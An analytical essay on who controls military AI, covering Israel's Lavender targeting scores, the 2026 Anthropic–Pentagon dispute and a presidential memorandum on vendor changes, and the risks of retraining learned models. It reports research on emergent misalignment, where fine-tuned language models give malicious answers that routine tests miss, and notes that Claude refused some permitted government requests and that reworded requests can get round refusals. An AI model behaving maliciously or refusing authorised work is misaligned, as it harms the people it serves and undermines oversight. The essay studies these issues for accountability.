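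Most of the public evidence comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

### What the officers said

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The system learned the characteristics of known members from training data and then looked for those characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious signs include frequent changes of address and sharing a WhatsApp group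 with a known militant.

Officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of the evidence against each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a selection.

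A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said his superiors were constantly shouting for more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the total depended on where the army set the threshold. At lower thresholds, he said, the list included many police officers and civil defence workers.

B. also said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Two officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said this limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. The limit for a senior commander sometimes exceeded 100.

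The army used a separate system, "Where's Daddy?", to alert officers when a marked person entered the family home. Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to this tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later thought it had been a serious decision, and said that senior officers did not make such decisions.

This testimony is detailed, but parts of it come from very few people. Several officers described the scores, but the claim that the threshold was lowered on slow days comes from B. The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet general approval for Lavender supposedly came about two weeks into the war. The system's influence may have been briefer than the 37,000 figure suggests, or that officer may have seen only part of the campaign.

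The best evidence that a threshold existed comes from the military. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The machine had been in use since 2021, but the magazine does not report that he called it Lavender.

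### The military's reply

The military answered in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law.

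In the statement, the military also denied approving civilian deaths by category. It said that commanders assess each strike on the information they have beforehand and do not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It added that most of the munitions were precision-guided and that it investigated exceptional incidents. The military accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

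The military gave a longer answer in October 2026, after the release of *NAZA* (a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage), a documentary in which 24 unnamed Israeli military personnel describe the war. Fabian's *Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous* reports the military's statement that AI had never independently selected a target, and that its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The military also argued that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages. According to a military source quoted in JNS's *No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm*, in the later stages an intelligence officer verifies the analysts' work, planners design the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and an operational commander approves, rejects or returns it. The source said commanders had turned down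 many strikes because of the risk to civilians.

The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a database can have a column of scores. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* quotes the military as saying that Lavender's output is not the "sole basis" for choosing a target, which leaves room for it to influence the decision. But the two sides contradict each other about the independent check. The military says that its directives required the check, and the officers say that the army let them skip it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

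### Later evidence

*NAZA*, a film produced by The Guardian, adds testimony but little that anyone can check. One interviewee says that Lavender had a 15 per cent margin of error and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel criticises the film for leaving out most speakers' roles, giving no dates or second sources for important claims, and not asking the military to respond before release. According to *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece against the film in The Jewish Chronicle, The Guardian has replied that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation.

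Evidence for the numerical limits on civilian deaths is stronger now than it was in 2024. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the military acknowledges using such numbers but says they determined how senior an officer had to be to approve a strike. It also describes an order from 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks putting up to 20 civilians at risk. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, which defends the military, agrees that tactical commanders gained authority over strikes with higher expected civilian casualties, but objects to treating the limits as quotas.

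In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their paper on Lavender. Rehak calculates that 100 targets at 15 civilians each meant at least 1,500 civilian deaths, but 15 was a maximum, and some strikes would have killed fewer. He also says the military lowered the threshold to match the aircraft and bombs available. This agrees with B.'s account but does not independently confirm it, because the paper relies on journalism, including work by Yuval Abraham, who reported on Lavender in 2024 and co-directed *NAZA*.

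Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender systematically violated international law. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found only that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations, which created a risk of breaking the rule that armies must distinguish between civilians and military targets.

### What happens when the threshold moves

An invented example shows how much the threshold can affect who is flagged. Suppose a system scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are members of an armed group. With a strict threshold, the system correctly flags 60 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of everyone else. Loosening the threshold raises those rates to 80 per cent and 1 per cent.

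| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 12,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 1,960 | 9,800 | 7,840 |
| Total flagged | 13,960 | 25,800 | 11,840 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 86% | 62% | 34% |

With the looser threshold, the system finds a third more members but makes five times as many mistakes. Non-members outnumber members by 49 to one, so a small rise in the error rate among them adds thousands of people to the list. The assumption that 2 per cent of the population are members roughly matches Israeli figures for Gaza. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a copy of a 2025 news investigation, describes an army intelligence database of about 47,000 named Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives.

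The last column matters most to an officer deciding whether to lower the threshold. About two-thirds of the people whom a lower threshold would add are not members. If the army has already attacked everyone on the strict list, as B. said his unit sometimes had, the next day's list consists entirely of these added people.

The formula for firing at an unknown aircraft applies here too. If killing an innocent person is as bad as letting an enemy go, the probability that the target is an enemy has to be above 50 per cent. That probability is 62 per cent across the whole of the looser list, but only 34 per cent for the people added to it. An officer who looked only at the average would approve attacks that the formula rules out. The case for attacking is weaker still when people are struck at home, because each mistake may also kill a family.

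The formula does not include the number of idle aircraft. A commander short of bombs might sensibly start with the highest scores and work down the list as more bombs arrived, but would still have to stop where the probability became too low. A change in the danger is a better reason to move the threshold. After 7 October, Israeli commanders could argue that leaving a Hamas fighter alive had become more dangerous, which would lower the probability they needed. But the reason B. gave was a shortage of targets.

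### How one number becomes a policy

Under the laws of war, someone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The law does not express doubt as a percentage, so if officers treat everyone the system flags as a target, whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt is acceptable. A government might debate for weeks whether to attack police, but a lower threshold could put thousands of them on a target list in an afternoon without anyone having proposed it.

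The training labels can also widen the list. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas operatives included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A system trained on these examples will tend to give high scores to civilians who communicate in similar ways. An officer who then lowers the threshold may think he is only accepting slightly weaker evidence of membership, when he is also adding more of these civilians to the list.

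The later stages of approval may not correct this. A commander who weighs expected civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant assumes that the target is a militant. If the target is not, the strike has no military advantage, and the estimate of civilian deaths leaves him out. Lawyers and commanders could catch the mistake if they looked again at the evidence that the target belongs to an armed group, but not if they reviewed only the building, the bomb and the number of neighbours.

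The American directive might require senior review before an armed drone could attack a new class of vehicle. But if a system only suggests targets, someone could change its threshold to include a new class of people without that review.

### Why the 90 per cent figure does not carry over

An error rate measured on a sample applies only to the list the sample came from. In the invented example, a check of the strict list would find that about 14 per cent of the flags were wrong. Applying that rate to the 11,840 people added by the looser threshold would give an estimate of about 1,660 mistakes, but the actual number is 7,840.

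The magazine does not report the threshold at which the army took its sample of several hundred. Even if the sample was accurate, the army could not rely on it after lowering the threshold. The 10 per cent error in the 2024 reporting and the 15 per cent in *NAZA* do not necessarily conflict, since they may apply to different thresholds.

The share of correct flags can change even if nobody changes the threshold. If only 5,000 of the million people were members, the strict setting would flag 3,000 of them and 1,990 others, so only 60 per cent of its flags would be correct. A threshold that an army has tested in a militant stronghold may therefore work badly in a district where few people belong to the group. A retrained model would also need a new check.

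The army's sample also seems to have measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries and police as well as an armed wing, rather than whether a strike would kill a fighter. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. If the phone changed hands after the check, the mistake could not have shown up in the sample.

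### Review time as a setting

On Patriot, the time operators had to review a target before an automatic launch was set in the computer. The 20 seconds officers spent reviewing a Lavender target seems to have started as a habit and become a protocol. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first, but stopped doing so once they thought the system was usually right. Patriot crews came to trust their computer in the same way before the 2003 shootdowns.

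The time available to review each person depends partly on the threshold. Suppose 20 analysts work ten hours a day, seven days a week, for a total of 1,400 hours. In one week, they could spend six minutes on each person on the strict list, but just over three on each person on the looser one. Lowering the threshold would also multiply the mistakes by five. Spending half an hour on each person on the looser list would take the same team more than nine weeks.

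What the reviewer checks matters as much as how long the review takes. A reviewer who listens for a male voice can tell when the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not when a man is using his brother's phone. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In the opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed.

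Some officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer thought junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but B.'s argument depends on the statistics being sound, and officers who lower the threshold to meet demand for targets expose the system to the same pressures.

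### Who should hold the threshold

One argument for letting commanders change the threshold is that they are responsible for the strikes, and the law expects them to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. They also know whether an attack is imminent and whether their troops are about to enter an area. They may need to raise the threshold quickly, for example when displaced families move into a district, and a distant reviewer could leave it too low for days.

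But commanders are also under pressure to produce targets. Ben Daniel recounts an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. A commander under such pressure can get more by lowering a threshold, and will see a longer list on the screen but not how many of the new names are wrong. Analysts have to check a sample to find that out, so a separate reviewer has a practical advantage as well as more independence.

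The two roles can be divided between a reviewer and the commanders. The reviewer, who would have no responsibility for the number of strikes, would set the minimum threshold at the lowest level supported by adequate test evidence. Commanders could choose any setting above that minimum. To go below it, they would need a new sample drawn only from the people the lower setting would add, because including the stronger cases higher up the list would hide errors among the added people. Checking 300 people for half an hour each takes 150 hours, which 15 analysts could do in a ten-hour day. Israel's army reportedly made a check of about that size in the first two weeks of the war, so urgency is a weak reason to skip one.

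A reviewer inside the army can also come under pressure, and a government can change who must approve what. The order of 7 October 2023 moved authority down to mid-ranking officers within hours of the attack. In 2026 the military raised the approval level for certain strikes in Gaza to as high as the chief of staff, according to Ynetnews' *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage*. To protect the reviewer's limit, only someone senior to the commander asking for more targets should be able to override it, and only in writing.

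How strict these rules need to be depends on what happens after the system flags someone. If the military's account is correct, a flag only starts an investigation, so lowering the threshold mostly gives the analysts more work. The unit could reasonably control that employment setting, provided the analysts had time for the extra names. If B.'s account is correct, the same change sent aircraft to people's homes after a 20-second check, and no field commander should have been able to make it alone.

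## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the rule against vendor changes

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American AI developer, from its supply chain after the company refused to allow the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In June President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no vendor could disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order restricts companies but does not specify which members of the armed forces may change such a system.

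### Two limits the company would not drop

Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text and can write answers or carry out tasks. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed some offensive cyber operations and intelligence work, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up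 to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

Anthropic had different reasons for its positions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This is a claim about performance, so good tests could show that it is wrong or out of date. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to deal with. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is not a question that tests can settle.

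Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions if the military called them in real time. If so, that process would have been too slow for anything connected to a weapon, since a warship's crew may have 90 seconds to stop a missile. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

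### The designation and the two lawsuits

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the second treats the company as essential to national security.

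Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Michael called the company hostile. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

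The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Lin, who heard the case under that law in San Francisco, blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that Anthropic had stated its terms openly, that the Pentagon could not state a reason to expect sabotage, and that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public.

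A company can challenge a designation under the second law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). That court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column, explains that this law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system, so the Pentagon did not have to show bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department,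 but it does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an American news report, quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her description seems fairer, since Anthropic had written the limit into its terms and defended it in negotiations for months. But the majority was also concerned with what the company might build into later versions of Claude.

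The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because her case concerned a different law. The courts still disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

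### A contract term, a trained refusal and a filter

A vendor can restrict a model in at least three ways, and they differ in who can remove them.

| Restriction | Who can remove it | Could a soldier in the field remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the contract | The vendor and the Pentagon, by agreeing on new wording | No, but a soldier could ignore it if nothing in the software enforces it |
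| A refusal trained into the model | Usually the vendor, by training a new model | No, although rewording a request sometimes gets round a refusal |
| A filter run by the vendor | The vendor, by changing its own software | No |

The two disputed limits on Claude Gov were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so a unit could have used Claude in an autonomous weapon without the company finding out. Like a Minuteman lock whose code the crew already knew, the limits worked only if people followed the rules.

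A trained refusal is harder to remove because it is part of the model and cannot simply be switched off. For other weapons, changing it would be called an engineering change. A model can also refuse work that the contract allows or accept work that the contract forbids. According to a PJ Media column, the appeals record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. It is unclear from the column whether training or a filter caused the refusals. Either way, a commander needs to know about such refusals before an operation and could not learn about them from the contract terms.

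A filter is separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. The commercial version of Claude has a filter that can sometimes intervene while someone is using the model. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. The agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to solve the problem.

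Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He was mistaken about Claude Gov. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the model does not change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. Michael's fear would be reasonable for a model that runs on the vendor's own computers or behind the vendor's filter.

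The government later dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might deliver a replacement with hidden faults. This worry has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its distrust of the company.

Much less is public about other laboratories' terms. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, but does not give the terms. Hegseth's January order suggests that the companies had to accept any lawful use of their systems. He also told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

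OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was criticising a competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of how the layer works. If OpenAI runs the layer and the layer can block requests, OpenAI has more practical control over the military's use of its model than Anthropic had through its contract.

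### What Memorandum 11 requires

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

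The word "capability" makes the clause stricter than a ban on interference, because a company that promised never to use a remote off switch would still have the capability. A vendor-run filter that can block a soldier's request seems to conflict with the clause for the same reason. Whether a trained refusal conflicts with it is less clear, because the vendor built the refusal in before delivery and may have no power over the model afterwards. A contract term does not disable anything, though the government could argue that a vendor who can enforce it in court can prevent use.

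The clause is also ambiguous about which actions the government can approve. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follow "materially modify", so they may apply only to modifications. On that reading, a vendor could not hold an off switch even if the government wanted it to. The White House fact sheet also applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading, and requires approval in advance. That reading is more sensible, since the government might want a vendor to be able to shut down a drone that an enemy has captured.

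The main penalty is the loss of contracts, including work as a subcontractor. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, so a single unapproved patch would probably not trigger the penalty. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

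The clause requires the "Federal Government" to approve changes to a model, but it does not specify which rank or office in the military may make or approve them. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not specify who should take that action. It also orders an update to Directive 3000.09, which could settle who has this authority.

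For now, a soldier who rewrote a drone's targeting software would not violate this clause, because a soldier is neither a company nor an adversary. If a lieutenant asked a company's technician to make the same change, the company might violate the clause, depending on whether a lieutenant's request counts as government approval. The soldier's change could be just as dangerous, but only other rules could prohibit it.

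In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, writes that the clause settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may be used for. He lists the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates.

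### If a vendor finds a dangerous fault

Suppose a company supplies the recognition model for an armed drone and discovers that, in one of every 500 night attacks, the model mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. The company has a correction ready and wants to send it to every drone over a data link at once, because people may die while officials review it.

Under the memorandum, the company should not be able to send the correction without the government's knowledge and approval. One good reason for this is that the correction might have a fault of its own. Another is that crews would not know that their weapon had changed or that the old test results no longer applied to it. An enemy who broke into the company's network could also use the company's link to the weapons.

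The formula for deciding whether to skip a test applies here too, but the company knows how often the model fails and the military knows how often it attacks at night, so the two sides would need to share their figures quickly. In an invented example, if the drones make a total of 20 attacks a night, the known fault leads to an average of 0.04 attacks on ambulances a night. If sending the correction untested would cause an average of 0.2 wrongful attacks, the break-even point is five nights.

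A commander can often reduce the danger before the correction is ready, by stopping automatic attacks at night or requiring an operator to confirm each target. Both are employment settings, so neither requires changing the model. The company should therefore send a warning first, which the memorandum does not prevent. The warning should state what goes wrong, when it happens and what crews should do in the meantime.

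The correction could follow a process like the one the Air Force uses for emergency changes to threat libraries. This would work for a small recognition model but would be much harder for a model like Claude, because the vendor would have to train and deliver a replacement.

The government could also approve one kind of emergency change in advance, such as an update that only turns off automatic attacks. The unit should still choose when to load it, because an update that took effect during an attack on the base could leave the crew without a defence they were counting on.

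The case becomes harder if officials reject the correction and keep flying the drones at night without extra checks. The company then cannot fix the problem technically, and should not be able to if elected leaders are to control the armed forces. It could go to Congress or the press. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, and 38 employees of major AI companies told her court that such treatment could discourage professional debate. A vendor that expects to lose its contracts for reporting a problem may stay silent, as some American submarine captains did about their disabled exploders.

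### Democratic command and the developer's knowledge

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Vendor limits could also pose a practical problem, because a force that buys models from eight companies could face eight sets of limits, and a crew under attack has no time to work out which apply. A future vendor might also set its limits for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as pleasing a foreign customer.

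This argument is very strong against a vendor that can switch off a weapon during a battle, but weaker against a contract term, which the Pentagon can read and reject before buying.

Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not question the military's expertise in running operations. A commander can lawfully send a weapon into conditions that nobody has tested, and the developer may be the first to know that the weapon is likely to fail there. But developers can be badly wrong about their own products, as the Bureau of Ordnance was about its torpedoes. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so it has little direct evidence of how Claude performs in the field.

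The two arguments can largely be reconciled for autonomous weapons. The vendor could state the range of conditions in which the model has been tested and hand over the evidence. The military could go beyond that range only after running its own tests and getting a named official's signature. The limit would loosen as the evidence improved, and the vendor would not need a veto.

This would not resolve the dispute over surveillance, which is mainly about what the law should allow. Nguyen wants Congress to set that limit, because the executive should not have to set it alone. Until Congress does, a company that objects can decline to sell, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Before Hegseth made his threat, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

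## What should differ for learned systems that log every change

Anthropic can change how Claude behaves on the Pentagon's networks only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. The recognition model in an attack drone is much smaller, and a technician with a good laptop and a few hundred new pictures could probably retrain one near the front. Retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, which is a reason to give crews less freedom than they had with older weapons. But one reason to give them more is that software can confine them to tested settings and record each one they choose.

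### Small changes with wide effects

Hand-written rules mostly have local effects. If an Aegis captain adds a height limit to a doctrine statement, the limit affects only the tracks that the statement covers. A neural network, the usual kind of learned recognition model, turns a picture into scores using millions of numbers called weights, and it uses largely the same weights for trucks, tanks and ambulances. Training it on a new truck adjusts many of those weights, so the scores for other vehicles can change too.

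Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how general the effect was. They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of these answers, asked each copy 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour, and counted the answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not.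 For example, when they asked a copy fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch in a hurried check of training data. When the researchers mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared in their tests when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, or three-quarters of the code. But a signal inside the model that they had linked to misalignment was already rising at 5 per cent bad data, when the tests still found nothing. A unit that retrained a model and ran only the standard tests could miss such a change.

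A quick trial in the field would be even less reliable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data with 168 questions outside their training subject, asking each question eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. If 27 per cent of answers are bad and a crew try five questions, the chance that all five answers look fine is about one in five. The real chance may be higher if the crew ask similar questions, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varies from question to question.

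These experiments do not show that every small update is dangerous. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples rarely produced misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by retraining on only 120 examples of secure code, although some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after longer retraining. The main danger is bad training data, and a unit that labels its own pictures between missions will probably have more of it than a laboratory.

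### New versions that fail where old ones succeeded

Even an update trained on good data can lose something. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a measure of this for image classifiers, the share of all test cases that flip in this way. A positive flip is the reverse, and the two are related to average accuracy by

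new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Suppose retraining raises the share of missile launchers a drone recognises from 90 to 93 per cent. In a test of 1,000 pictures, the drone may now recognise 30 launchers it used to miss, or it may recognise 80 it used to miss and miss 50 it used to recognise. If most of those 50 are launchers in snow, the update will make the weapon worse for a unit in the mountains, even though its designers can truthfully report an improvement.

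*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in real releases of language models. It compared six pairs of old and new versions, and each new version was better on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of short programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Some failures were on very simple questions. For example, one new version answered that the loudest animal on earth was the howler monkey, when the old version had correctly answered the blue whale.

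The researchers also looked for a warning sign that would identify these failures as they happened, such as low confidence in the new version or a large shift in its probabilities. No sign worked for every task and every update. On one multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence was a fairly good guide when the researchers already knew which questions the old version had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, it scored between 0.59 and 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A drone crew looking at a new object would not know whether the old version would have identified it correctly.

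Sheng and Lu propose sending the riskiest cases back to the old version of a model. When they did this with 10 per cent of cases, they also lost some of the new version's correct answers. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Keeping the old version available is still sensible, because a commander can return to it if the new one performs poorly.

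*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips in classifiers are most likely when an update adds new categories, as when a drone that recognised only missile launchers is trained to recognise supply trucks too. In a negative flip, the new model gets wrong a picture that the old one got right, and in extreme cases the old model had been highly confident in its answer. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that training on the old and new data together still gave a high rate of negative flips.

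An update can also weaken a model without causing a visible error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases where the updated model still classifies an ordinary image correctly but is easier to fool with a deliberately altered one. Ordinary regression testing would not reveal this, so testers also need to rerun their attempts to deceive the weapon.

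### How much of this applies to target recognition

Emergent misalignment probably applies least. Wang and colleagues think that a language model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the nasty ones. A recognition model that only draws a box around a vehicle and gives it a score has no such characters. Retraining it on trucks might make it worse at recognising ambulances, but there is no reason to expect malice. The finding is more relevant to a language model that helps officers choose targets, though the strongest effects came from data that the researchers had made wrong on purpose.

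The research on negative flips applies much more directly, since researchers have studied them in image classifiers for years. But the usual test sets are ordinary photographs, whereas a drone may have to work with shaky thermal video of a vehicle under a net. Sheng and Lu also compared whole new releases, which may differ from each other more than a model changes in a small field update. None of these studies measured a weapon, so they are a good reason to test for negative flips, but they don't establish how often flips would happen on a drone.

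The most useful test is simple. The design authority can run the old and new models on the same pictures and list every object that only the old one recognised and every civilian vehicle that only the new one mistook for a target. Someone who knows the area where the drones will fly should read both lists before anyone approves the update. Researchers have found ways to train models with fewer of these new errors, called negative flips, in some cases without reducing average accuracy, so the lists may get shorter.

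### Crews cannot see the fault, and fleets share it

When Lockwood's staff dropped torpedo exploders onto a steel plate in 1943, they could open them afterwards and see what had jammed. A crew cannot inspect a neural network this way. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They then searched for the features that had become more active and narrowed these down to ten that strongly affected the misalignment. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for and had examples of it. A drone unit would not have the equipment to do this and, in most cases, would not know what to look for.

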